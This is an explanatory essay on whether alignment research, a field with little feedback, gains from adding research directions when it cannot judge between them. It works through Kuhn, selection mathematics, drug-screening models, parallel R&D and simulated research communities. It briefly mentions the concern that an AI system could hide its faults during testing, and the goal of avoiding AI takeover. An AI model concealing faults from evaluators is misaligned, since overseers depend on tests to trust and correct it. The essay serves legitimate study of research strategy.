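# Choosing between research directions as the limit on progress in fields with little feedback

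## The claim and the idea it opposes

A research direction is a line of work that pursues one approach to a problem with its own methods. Most fields have several at once. Cancer researchers, for example, work on drugs that poison dividing cells and on treatments that help the patient's immune system attack the tumour, which share a goal but few techniques. One argument about how such fields progress holds that new research directions do little to advance a field, however good some of them are, unless researchers can tell which ones are working.

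People make this argument most strongly about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers intend. The systems that would decisively test alignment methods do not exist yet. The opposing view, which makes a good deal of sense, is that a field that cannot yet judge its research directions should try more of them.

### Research as generation and selection

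The argument treats research as a search with two steps. Generation produces new research directions or ideas, and selection determines which directions get more people and money and which the field drops. Selection happens through many separate decisions, with no committee choosing for the whole field. A funder turns down a proposal, a doctoral student picks one supervisor over another, or a laboratory lets a project lapse when its leader moves away. After ten years of such choices, one direction can have two hundred people and another none.

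Philosophers of science once made a similar distinction between thinking up an idea and justifying it. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn denied that the two can be separated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, that denial helped to convince early critics that he was making science out to be irrational. His objection applies here in part, since a researcher may think of an idea and reject it within a few hours. But the argument about fields requires only that one activity can fail while the other succeeds. A field may have many directions and no way to rank them, or it may have an excellent test but no ideas worth testing.

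Choosing between research directions depends on validating signals, which are observations that show whether a direction is making progress on its intended problem. A bakery can try a new dough every Monday and learn from the week's sales whether customers like it. But a firm that makes bridge paint needs it to keep rust off steel for forty years, so a chemist who mixes six formulas today will have retired before anyone knows which was best. Even then the answer will be unclear, because one bridge stood by the sea and a careless crew painted another.

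Instead of waiting to see how paint lasts on bridges, the paint firm can put painted plates in a cabinet of salt mist for a month and count the rust spots. This is a proxy test, run now on something that stands in for the real target. The cabinet's usefulness depends on its predictive validity, the correlation across candidates between test scores and the outcome that matters. The firm can usefully keep inventing formulas if those that do well in the cabinet also last on bridges, but it learns nothing from the test if the two rankings are unrelated.

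A field is feedback-poor when its validating signals, like the paint firm's, are rare, late, noisy or only loosely tied to its goal. Researchers can wait for a late signal or repeat a noisy test, but neither helps when the test measures the wrong thing.

### Why researchers call alignment pre-paradigmatic

Alignment research is varied. Some researchers study interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI model is computing from its internal activity. Others work on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Still others work on agent foundations, the search for the right concepts and definitions for describing agents. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that these directions are united by a shared goal rather than a shared methodology.

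*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note on agent foundations, uses the word to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though they broadly agree on a cluster of problems. The term goes back to Kuhn (1962), who recalls in the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* a year he spent among social scientists. Their open disagreements about legitimate problems and methods struck him because astronomers and chemists seldom have them. He doubted that natural scientists have firmer answers to such questions. He attributed the difference to paradigms, which he defines as "universally recognized scientific achievements that for a time provide model problems and solutions".

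A paradigm matters for choosing between research directions because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the community also judges new proposed solutions against it. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, including "standards of solution". *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) quotes Kuhn as saying that these arguments "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement".

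A measurement is worth less when people don't know what it bears on, because they can't yet use it to validate ideas. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives the example of eighteenth-century experimenters who measured electrical attraction with devices like the pan balance. Their results were neither consistent nor simple, and nobody could connect them to the rest of electrical research. Coulomb had a later paradigm to work from, so he knew what sort of apparatus would give a meaningful result.

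Kuhn thought his own division into periods before and after a paradigm was "much too schematic", because something much like a paradigm already guides each of the schools that compete before it. This caveat is useful for alignment, where a research direction can have a good standard for work done within it even though the field has no standard for comparing it with other directions.

Alignment researchers disagree about what success would be. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment. Task reliability means that a system does what its users and developers want. Social judiciousness means that it does not create or worsen harmful trends in the society where people use it. Takeover avoidance means that a very capable system does not pursue undesirable aims of its own beyond human control.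 Their example is research that makes language models invent fewer falsehoods. This improves task reliability, and may improve social judiciousness by reducing misinformation. But a researcher concerned with takeover may consider it a step backwards unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the system more competent. Researchers also disagree about which work belongs to the field. *PSA*, a forum post, finds little that "unarguably" tries to align superintelligent AI directly, and concedes that where to draw the line is debatable.

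Other parts of AI research have public benchmarks that let anyone compare results from different groups. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives the examples of ImageNet, for recognising pictures, and GLUE, for language tasks. Alignment researchers have the harder task of showing that certain failures will not happen even when someone or something tries to cause them. They cannot provoke a catastrophe to see whether a safeguard holds, and a system that passes a test may have hidden its faults during it. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the sample, and the uncertainty range extends to 28%, so this is weak evidence that outside checking is uncommon. Marks (2025), who works in the field, complains in *Towards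 Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that it is hard to tell which research bets are succeeding.

People disagree about how far this still holds in 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job, thinks alignment has turned out easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times and learn from the failures. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. He adds that they are still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman. Here, a superhuman system is one whose work people cannot reliably check by their own judgement.

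### The case for trying more directions

Many people think alignment researchers should spread out across different approaches because nobody knows which will work. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* suggests that researchers' different formulations of the problem may benefit the field, since different people then make progress on different parts of it. In a reply to Marks, Richard Ngo is content for junior researchers to disagree with one another and pursue whichever bets they like, because he thinks uncertainty is the right response to a field this confusing.

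Arithmetic seems to support them. Suppose the base rate, the share of candidate directions that would succeed, is 5%. Each direction then fails with probability 0.95, and *n* independent directions all fail with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Directions tried | Average number that work | Chance that at least one works | Chance that one picked at random works |
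|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 87% | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Twenty directions give a 64% chance that at least one works, and sixty give 95%. On these figures, a funder with no idea which directions are good can still make one success nearly certain by paying for enough of them, even though each is unlikely to work. The gains shrink from 64 percentage points for the first twenty directions to 23 for the next twenty and 8 for the twenty after that, but only because there is less left to gain.

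The calculation assumes that the sixty directions are independent, and they may not be. If they all rest on one belief about how future AI systems will work, and that belief is false, they all fail. The calculation also tacitly assumes that the field will recognise and adopt a direction that works. The 95% is only the chance that at least one of the sixty works, and nobody benefits unless the field adopts it. The relevant quantity is therefore the chance that at least one direction works, multiplied by the chance that the field adopts a working direction given that one exists.

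With perfect recognition, the second factor is 1 and the optimistic figures are correct. With blind choice, it falls from about 8% when there are twenty directions to about 5% when there are sixty. This cancels the rise in the first factor, so the last column of the table is constant. A field that can back three directions does better than one that can back only one, but if it chooses them blindly, its chance of including a working one is 14%, whether it chooses from twenty candidates or sixty.

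Researchers do not always need to recognize which direction works. If developers can apply the methods from every direction at once, and the methods do not interfere with one another, a working method will help even if nobody knows which one it is. In other cases, success is obvious to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that a field leaves its pre-paradigm period when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that it draws adherents away from the others. Anyone who recommends pursuing more directions is relying on the methods being usable together, on success being obvious, or on the field being able to judge the directions well enough.

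### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the opposing argument runs as follows.

1. A field progresses by generating research directions and then moving people and money towards the ones that work.
2. It can move them reliably only if validating signals arrive before it has to commit itself.
3. In a feedback-poor field such signals are rare, late, noisy or only loosely tied to the goal.
4. Alignment is a feedback-poor field.
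5. The directions that alignment researchers already have probably include some that would work.
6. New directions do not by themselves bring better signals.
7. Therefore adding directions to alignment will do little for progress unless its means of selection improve as well.

The first three premises are close to definitions, and most of the disagreement is about the others. Someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's view will deny that alignment has little feedback, because developers already learn a good deal from failures in today's systems. That dispute depends on how much developers can learn about later models from current ones. Reasoning about superhuman systems and proxy tests on current models are both relevant to that question.

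The conclusion depends on the premise about the existing stock of directions, which is easy to overlook. If a field has five independent directions and the same 5% base rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them works, and even a flawless judge cannot raise that figure. Such a field is short of ideas. The argument applies only where the stock is large enough, or the base rate high enough, that at least one direction is likely to work.

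Some research directions are themselves ways of testing, which counts against the premise that new directions bring no signals with them. If interpretability succeeded, researchers could look inside a model and check what another group's training method had done to it. A Kuhnian breakthrough also counts against the premise, since the winning school supplies both a solution and the standard for judging later ones. A defender of the argument can answer that such work belongs under selection, and that the conclusion already recommends paying for it. This answer is fair, but a defender who gives it concedes that a funder cannot always know in advance which kind of direction it is paying for.

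### How strong a claim

"Will do little" can mean several things, and evidence for a mild version does not establish a severe one.

In its strongest form, the claim is that more research directions are useless without selection. This is true when the choice is completely blind, as the table shows. Whether it is true of any real field depends on how much better than chance people can do when they choose between ideas, so experiments on judgement are direct evidence. History is also direct evidence, because a field that advanced for decades without a good test would count against the claim.

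A milder reading is that the returns to extra directions shrink as selection weakens. On this reading, a sixtieth direction is worth less to a field whose tests have low predictive validity than to an otherwise identical field whose tests are good. This effect is separate from the diminishing returns in the table, which occur even when recognition is perfect. Its size can be calculated under stated assumptions. It can also be checked against the record of industries that count both their candidates and their successes, and against recent trials in which AI systems suddenly made research ideas much easier to produce. The drug industry's falling productivity is the best-known example from the industry record. Someone can accept this reading and still favour more directions, since a small return is worth having if the extra directions cost little enough.

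The remaining possibility is that, past some point, adding another direction leaves the field worse off. This could happen in several ways. People and money may be spread so thinly that no direction gets far enough to show whether it works. A poor direction may do well on a weak test by luck and draw researchers away from a better one. Or the schools may lose the ability to use one another's results. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns of roughly this last problem, saying that the rapid proliferation of directions could fragment the field in the future, but it does not measure the effect. Simulated research communities can test these mechanisms by varying the number of directions while everything else stays fixed, but showing whether they operate in alignment requires observing how directions there win people and money. A finding of harm would change the advice most, because a funder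 would then have reason to turn down a new direction even if it cost nothing.

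## What the mathematics says about adding candidates when the test is weak

Having more directions to choose from helps a good deal when researchers always pick the best one, but not at all when they pick at random. Simple models can show what happens when their choices are better than random but imperfect. Figures without a named source are calculated from the stated assumptions, so they describe a model rather than any real field.

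### Backing the top scorer

Suppose the true values of all possible directions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one direction in six then has a value above 1, and about one in 740 has a value above 3. Suppose also that a field tests *N* directions and backs the one that scores highest.

With a perfect test, the field always picks the best direction it has. Its value averages 1.54 with 10 directions, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds less because very good directions are rare.

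With a weak test, the top scorer is often not the best direction, because part of a high score is luck. If the test has predictive validity *r*, a direction that scores *z* standard deviations above average has an expected true value *rz* standard deviations above average. If the field backs the top scorer among *N* candidates, that direction's expected true value is *r* times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws.

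| Directions tested | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 3.24 |

Choosing among 10 directions using a test with *r* = 0.5 works better than choosing among 1,000 using a test with *r* = 0.2. With the weaker test, the field would need about 10,000 directions to match this. Going from 10 directions to 100 adds 0.97 when the test is perfect but only 0.19 when *r* is 0.2.

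This supports the milder reading of the claim, that extra directions add less as selection weakens. It counts against the strongest reading, because extra directions still add something unless *r* is exactly zero.

Whether a field gains more from adding directions or from improving its test depends on how many directions it has and how good the test already is. Going from 10 directions to 100 raises the expected value by 63%, whatever the test, while raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by only 20%. A field with 10 directions and an *r* of 0.5 would therefore gain more from 90 new directions, provided it could test them all equally well without using more resources. If *r* is 0.1, however, raising it to 0.2 doubles the expected value, a larger gain than the 90 new directions would bring. Adding directions also helps less when the list is already long. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only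 19%, slightly less than raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6.

### When a direction either works or fails

Often people want to know whether a direction works at all, and the test either passes or fails it. At the same base rate of 5%, twenty directions include, on average, one good one and nineteen bad ones. A test that passes 80% of good directions and 30% of bad ones would then pass an average of 0.8 good directions and 5.7 bad ones. The positive predictive value, the share of passing directions that are good, is 0.8 out of 6.5, or 12%.

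With 200 directions, the test passes 8 good ones and 57 bad ones, so the positive predictive value is still 12%. Ten times as many good directions pass, but so do ten times as many bad ones. With either number of directions, a funder who backs three that pass has about a one-in-three chance of including a good one. Choosing three blindly gives a 14% chance, and the improvement over that comes entirely from the test.

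Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the same problem in AI, where a language model produces many answers to a question and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The verifier may be another model or a set of software tests. If someone picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ),

where *s* is the chance that a random candidate passes and *a* is the chance that it is good and passes. The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all. It soon approaches 1, which leaves *a*/*s*, the positive predictive value. In the example above, *a* is 0.04 and *s* is 0.325. The chance of ending up with a good direction is 4% with one candidate, 11% with five and 12% with ten. After that it hardly moves.

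Researchers can observe this in experiments with language models because they know the right answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model produced 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. A perfect verifier found a correct answer to 77.2% of the problems, which were all the problems the model had answered correctly at least once. The researchers then reversed some of the verifier's verdicts. Success fell to 53.1% when they reversed 10% of them, to 28.7% at 30%, and to 21.1% at 50%, about the same as without selection. The answers were the same throughout, so the whole loss came from selection. A verifier that checked only an answer's format did no better than a coin flip, even though it measured a real property of the answer.

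The same pattern holds for larger numbers of answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer eventually passed 95%, but the usual methods of picking an answer stopped improving at around 100 answers.

These conditions are good for studying selection but are an imperfect guide to research. A failed research direction may leave behind useful methods, unlike a wrong answer to a school problem, which takes little effort to produce and teaches nobody anything. The experiments do show that the ceiling in the formula also occurs in practice.

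A field can raise the ceiling in several ways, including passing fewer bad directions and catching more good ones. In the worked example, halving the share of bad directions that pass, from 30% to 15%, raises the positive predictive value from 12% to 22%, while catching every good direction raises it only to 15%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise advises that, when there are many candidates, it is acceptable for an AI verifier to miss some good ones as long as its passes are reliable.

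Better ideas also help. If the base rate rises from 5% to 20%, then 40% of the directions that pass the same test will be good. The argument about selection therefore counts against relying on more directions, but it does not show that better ones are of little use. If people think of the most promising directions first, however, and the later ones have a base rate of 2%, only 5% of the later ones that pass will be good.

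*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related problem in AI. When a model's answer to a problem passes only after many failed attempts, it is more likely to be a false positive than an answer that passed early. The failures are evidence that the problem is hard for the model, and on a very hard problem most passes are false positives. By the same reasoning, people should be more suspicious of an attempt that passes after sixty others have failed than of a first attempt that passes with the same test result.

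Extra attempts can be harmful if faulty candidates pass the test and acting on them does serious damage. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write up to 200 programs for each coding task. They accepted a program if it passed the standard tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. An accepted program earned 1 point if it was correct and lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the scenario, if it was faulty. Although the scoring deducted nothing for computing time, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because a faulty program lost more points than a correct one earned.

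### A fixed budget for testing

The analysis so far has assumed that testing a new direction takes no people or experiments away from the others. More often, a field has a limited number of both, so each new direction leaves fewer for the rest.

Suppose a field can make 100 observations, shares them equally among *N* directions, and backs the direction with the highest average. Each observation gives a direction's true value plus random noise. When the noise has 20 times the variance of the true values, the noise in each direction's average has 0.2*N* times the variance of the true values. The predictive validity is then 1/√(1 + 0.2*N*), which falls as *N* rises. The table also shows a case in which the noise has the same variance as the true values.

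| Directions sharing 100 observations | Expected value of the pick, very noisy | Expected value of the pick, less noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 1.70 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 1.77 |

The best number of directions is about 10 in the very noisy case and near 50 in the cleaner one. There is a best number because adding directions raises the value of the best one on the list, quickly at first and then very slowly, but also makes every comparison less reliable. Once noise dominates, *r* falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, which is faster than the value of the best available direction rises.

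There are realistic conditions in which adding a direction leaves a field worse off, and they become more common as feedback gets poorer. If people cannot judge directions because each observation is very noisy, and the total number of observations is fixed, they should try fewer directions. Being unable to judge directions is therefore not always a reason to try more of them. The exact number matters little within a broad range. In the very noisy case, anything from 5 to 20 directions gives at least 92% of the best result, while 100 directions give less than two-thirds of it.

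The calculation depends heavily on the fixed budget. If each new direction comes with its own people and money, it does not take observations from the others. If every direction gets five observations in the very noisy case, however many directions there are, 20 directions give 0.84, as before, but 100 give 1.12. A new funder who pays for a new group may therefore help a field even where an existing funder would harm it by dividing the same money further.

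### The winner's score

People who choose the option with the highest score also tend to overestimate it. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest is likely to be one whose error happened to be positive, so the choice tends to disappoint. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

*Optimizer's curse*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. According to a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007, it averages 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, and the option with the highest estimate is then the best one 73% of the time. At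 three standard errors, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper had shown the disappointment shrinking too quickly.

In the model of directions above, the winner's score is 1/*r*² times its true value. Noise widens the spread of scores by a factor of 1/*r*, and only a fraction *r* of the winner's lead, measured in units of that spread, carries over to its true value. If the field tests 100 directions with *r* = 0.5, the winner scores about 5.0 and is worth about 1.25. With *r* = 0.2, the winner scores about 12.5 and is worth 0.5, so the weaker test picks a worse direction and gives it a higher score.

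*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, stresses that the curse affects the estimate of the chosen option's value and need not make the choice bad. This is true when the field has tested every direction equally well. The correction then scales all the scores down by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best bet.

But the order can change when some directions have been tested much better than others. Suppose a well-tested direction scores 2 with a noise variance of 1, and a newer one scores 3 with a noise variance of 5. Dividing each score by one plus its noise variance corrects for the noise and gives 1.0 for the well-tested direction and 0.5 for the newer one, so choosing by raw score would pick the wrong direction.

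New directions usually have less evidence behind them, so choosing by raw score can do serious damage. Imagine a field with ten directions, each tested with a noise variance of 1. The direction with the highest score has a true value of 1.09 on average. Someone then adds ninety directions tested with a noise variance of 20, while the original ten are tested as before. The highest raw score now almost always belongs to a new direction, whose true value averages only about 0.54, roughly half the earlier figure. A field that made the correction would lose nothing, because it would back a new direction only when the evidence justified it.

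This mechanism is a bigger problem for the optimist than the fixed budget, because extra money does not remove it. But it requires people to be naive about weak evidence, and many are suspicious of striking results from new work. The model cannot show whether researchers and funders discount such results enough, because that depends on how people behave.

### Scannell and Bosley's model

The best-known treatment of the trade-off between the number of candidates and the quality of the test is about drug discovery. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) wanted to explain why finding a new drug had become much more expensive even though drug discovery tools had improved enormously.

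In the model, each candidate has a test score and a true outcome, such as how well it would do with the regulator. Scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, and the test's predictive validity can vary. A candidate passes if its score exceeds one threshold and is good if its outcome exceeds another. The positive predictive value is the probability that a candidate passes and is good, divided by the probability that it passes.

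The score threshold also represents throughput, the number of candidates a company can screen. A company that needs one candidate and can screen a hundred will accept the top 1%, so it sets the threshold 2.32 standard deviations above average. If it can screen a thousand, it can accept only the top 0.1% and set the threshold at 3.09.

Scannell and Bosley varied the number of candidates screened up to ten million and tried two base rates, one good candidate in 100 and one in 100,000. Across much of this range, raising the predictive validity by 0.1 improved the positive predictive value more than screening ten times as many candidates did. They suspect that most people in drug research would consider a change of 0.1 too small to distinguish from noise and a tenfold increase in the number screened large.

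Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, the test's predictive validity is 0.4, and the company accepts only the top candidate in 10,000. By their equations, about 21% of accepted candidates will be good. Screening ten times as many candidates raises this to about 28%, whereas raising the predictive validity to 0.5 instead raises it to about 35%.

The comparison reverses for short lists. If the company accepts the top tenth of candidates, about 4% of those accepted are good. Being able to accept only the top hundredth raises this to about 9%, while the better test raises it to about 5%. Scannell and Bosley's main finding cannot simply be carried over from drug screening to alignment, because a research field has tens of directions to choose from, not millions of molecules.

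Another of their findings applies more easily to choosing research directions. Increasing throughput by several orders of magnitude achieved almost nothing when predictive validity was very low, but more throughput helped a great deal when validity was high. Good tests and large numbers of candidates therefore make each other more valuable. A field that improves its test then has more reason to look for new directions.

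#### Several tests in a row

In a model by Scannell and Bosley, combining several weaker tests worked less well than using one good test. Each candidate had to pass the tests in turn, with every test accepting the top tenth and the top tenth of candidates counting as good. One test with a predictive validity of 0.9 required screening 14 candidates for each good one found. Two tests at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70. The single test also gave a higher positive predictive value than either combination.

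Combining weak tests still helped, but it required many candidates. Four tests at 0.3 raised the share of good candidates from 10% to 48%, but they rejected so many good ones that it took about 739 candidates to find one that was good. Four tests at 0.9 raised the share to 91% and needed 22 candidates. A drug company can sometimes supply 739 candidates, but a research field is unlikely to have that many directions.

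Scannell and Bosley found that adding a test can make decisions worse when the new test agrees closely with the old one but correlates only weakly with the real outcome. Suppose the old test correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, the new one at 0.3, and the two tests at 0.9 with each other. Then, among directions with the same score on the old test, those that score higher on the new one have worse outcomes on average.

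For example, suppose two panels review research proposals, and good writing sways both, the new panel more than the old. If two proposals get equal marks from the old panel but the new panel prefers one, that one is probably better written, so more of its original mark came from its writing and less from its merits. Requiring proposals to please both panels therefore selects for good writing.

Iyengar found something similar with AI judges. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling on success if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. Agreement between evaluators is therefore weak evidence that they are right unless they tend to make different mistakes.

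#### Knowing how good the test is

Predictive validity is hard to measure. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, points out that nobody finds out how rejected candidates would have done, because those candidates never reach patients. It also estimates that telling a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes hundreds of cases. A field with forty directions, most of them unfinished, has too few cases to do this by counting successes. Its researchers would have to judge from how the test works whether good scores are likely to mean good outcomes.

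A trial's pass rate does not show how well the trial predicts success. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) describes a trial that 39% of candidates pass whatever its predictive validity. Raising that validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance that a passing drug will be profitable by 18%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that chance by only 1.5%. These figures suggest that the worst tests are the most worth improving, though much of the difference between the two gains comes from the trial's leniency. Only about 2% of the candidates would be profitable, so even a flawless trial that passed 39% of them would mostly pass unprofitable drugs.

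### Nelson's case for parallel development

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for pursuing several approaches at once. His *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommended this to the US Air Force for projects that sought large technical advances, where nobody knew which approach was best and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through in detail an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject.

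The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the flight reveals a good design, which will need another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and will need $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes are good, the Air Force picks one at random.

With one prototype, the aircraft costs $90 million on average and takes 58 months. A second prototype raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40% to 64% and lowers the averages to $88 million and 50.8 months. Further prototypes save more time but raise the average cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes are best.

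The advantage of extra prototypes depends on how well the test flight distinguishes good designs from poor ones. If it revealed nothing, a second prototype would add $10 million and save no time. Suppose instead that the flight is like the weak test above, passing 80% of good designs and 30% of poor ones, and that the Air Force picks at random among the designs that pass, or among all of them if none does. The best number of prototypes then falls from three to one. With two prototypes, the Air Force ends up with a good design 52% of the time, at an average cost of $94 million and after an average of 54.4 months. Counting delay at $1 million a month, the total is $148.4 million, compared with $148 million for one prototype.

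According to RAND's summary of the 1959 work, parallel work may be a very good strategy, but only "if it is possible to reduce uncertainty substantially in the early stages". Nelson's argument is often a good reason to try more approaches, but it gives little support for trying them on the grounds that no one can judge them yet.

#### Dropping directions in stages

Scherer criticises Nelson for comparing only programmes that build all their prototypes at the same time. The Air Force could instead build one prototype, continue with it if it was good, and otherwise try another. With up to three attempts, this approach costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. It is cheaper than any of Nelson's parallel programmes because the Air Force does not pay for prototypes it turns out not to need.

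Running projects in batches is often better than running them all at once or one at a time. Scherer considered projects that each have a 1% chance of success and found that spreading them over two periods was much more profitable than starting them all together. Using more than two periods added little benefit. In one case, the best plan was to run 108 projects if they all had to start together, but as many as 174 if they could run in two stages. The two-stage plan could include more projects because a success in the first stage would make the second unnecessary.

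Staging also changes the fixed-budget calculation, which gives every direction the same number of observations even if it looks hopeless. A field can start with twenty directions, make a rough check of each, and spend most of its observations on the few that do best. The field can then consider more directions at first than equal sharing would justify. But the rough check has to provide some information. Staging is least useful where early results are misleading, because a direction that looks bad for its first five years and works in the sixth will be dropped.

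### Rare great successes and shared mistakes

The normal distribution may understate the value of adding candidates, because it makes extraordinary directions almost impossible. But Scherer reports studies in which the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for between 48% and 93% of the profits. When a few successes are enormous, missing one is a large loss, so there is more reason to search widely.

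He illustrates this with a dartboard that has 100 payoffs of very unequal size. Each throw represents a research project and hits one payoff at random. The average payoff is $7,032. If a throw costs $4,000 or less, it is worth making at least 100 throws, even though many will hit payoffs already claimed. But the thrower keeps everything he hits and never has to recognise which payoffs are valuable. This fits companies that can launch all their products and let customers decide, but it fits less well when a field must commit to one direction before learning what any of them is worth.

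Great successes can also be easier to recognise. Suppose the values of most directions follow a standard normal distribution, but one direction in a hundred is worth 10. The test adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, so it ranks ordinary directions poorly. But the highest score among 100 ordinary directions averages about 5.6, so a direction worth 10 will nearly always stand out. Trying a hundred directions instead of ten raises the chance of including one worth 10 from 10% to 63%. Here the field should try many directions, even though its test is weak.

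This depends on the errors being modest. If one worthless direction in a hundred also scores near 10, because its advocates are persuasive or a flaw in the test favours it, half of the outstanding scores will be false. The chance of a rare great success is a reason to consider more candidates only if scoring errors this large are even rarer.

Some successes can be recognised without judgement. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts only correct proofs, so there are no false passes and more attempts can only help. The case against adding directions therefore does not apply in a field that has something like a proof checker.

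The directions may also be more alike than the mathematical models assume. In Iyengar's data, a language model solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them, but they solved only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A different language model tended to fail on the same ones. Research directions that share an assumption could likewise fail together. If half of the variance in value is common to every direction, the best of 100 is on average only 1.77 standard deviations above what they have in common, compared with 2.51 when they are independent.

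Evaluators can also share a bias that favours some directions over others and recurs every time someone repeats the test. Unlike overrating every direction equally, this bias distorts the ranking. Scannell and Bosley include it in part of their model as a signal that is real and repeatable but unrelated to the outcome that matters. A test with enough of this bias can give highly consistent results and still be nearly useless.

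Suppose evaluators in the very noisy case with 100 observations have a bias of this kind, with three times the variance of the true values. The predictive validity then cannot exceed 0.5, however many observations they make. The best result falls from 0.89 to 0.66, which supports the claim that weak selection limits progress. But the best number of directions rises from about 10 to about 20. Concentrating on a few directions helps mainly by letting people test each one more thoroughly, which achieves less when the same bias affects every test. A field with unreliable measurements should therefore consider fewer directions. When all of a field's evaluators share the same bias, it gains less from narrowing its list and more from finding a different kind of test.

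## Simulated research communities and how they settle on an approach

Researchers choose between directions repeatedly, and each round of choices affects the evidence available for the next. If most people leave a good direction after a few unlucky results, few remain to discover the mistake, and it can last for decades. This is hard to study in real fields because people seldom learn which abandoned directions would have worked. In a simulation, the programmer decides in advance which approach is better and counts how often a simulated community settles on it.

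### Zollman's model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman described the best-known simulation of this kind in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapting a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher has a degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever one looks more promising. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, but those who try the new one get a noisy result and share it with the colleagues they are in contact with. Everyone who hears the result revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

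Zollman gives an example with four researchers who share all their results. The new treatment is better, but the two who try it, C and D, both get mildly discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment used | Belief after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
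| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Each discouraging result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the two together multiply them by four-ninths. D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so none of them tests the new one again. Although the new treatment is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

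If D had not heard about C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to 0.56. D would have tried the new treatment again, with a 60% chance of a more encouraging result.

Zollman then simulated small groups with random initial beliefs, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers who heard only from their two neighbours in a circle settled on the better treatment more often than those who heard everyone's results, but they took much longer. He also tried every network of three to six researchers. Networks with fewer links tended to be more reliable, because a run of unlucky results misled only the few researchers who heard about it. When only one researcher was still trying the new treatment, a fully connected group of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to abandon it in the next round.

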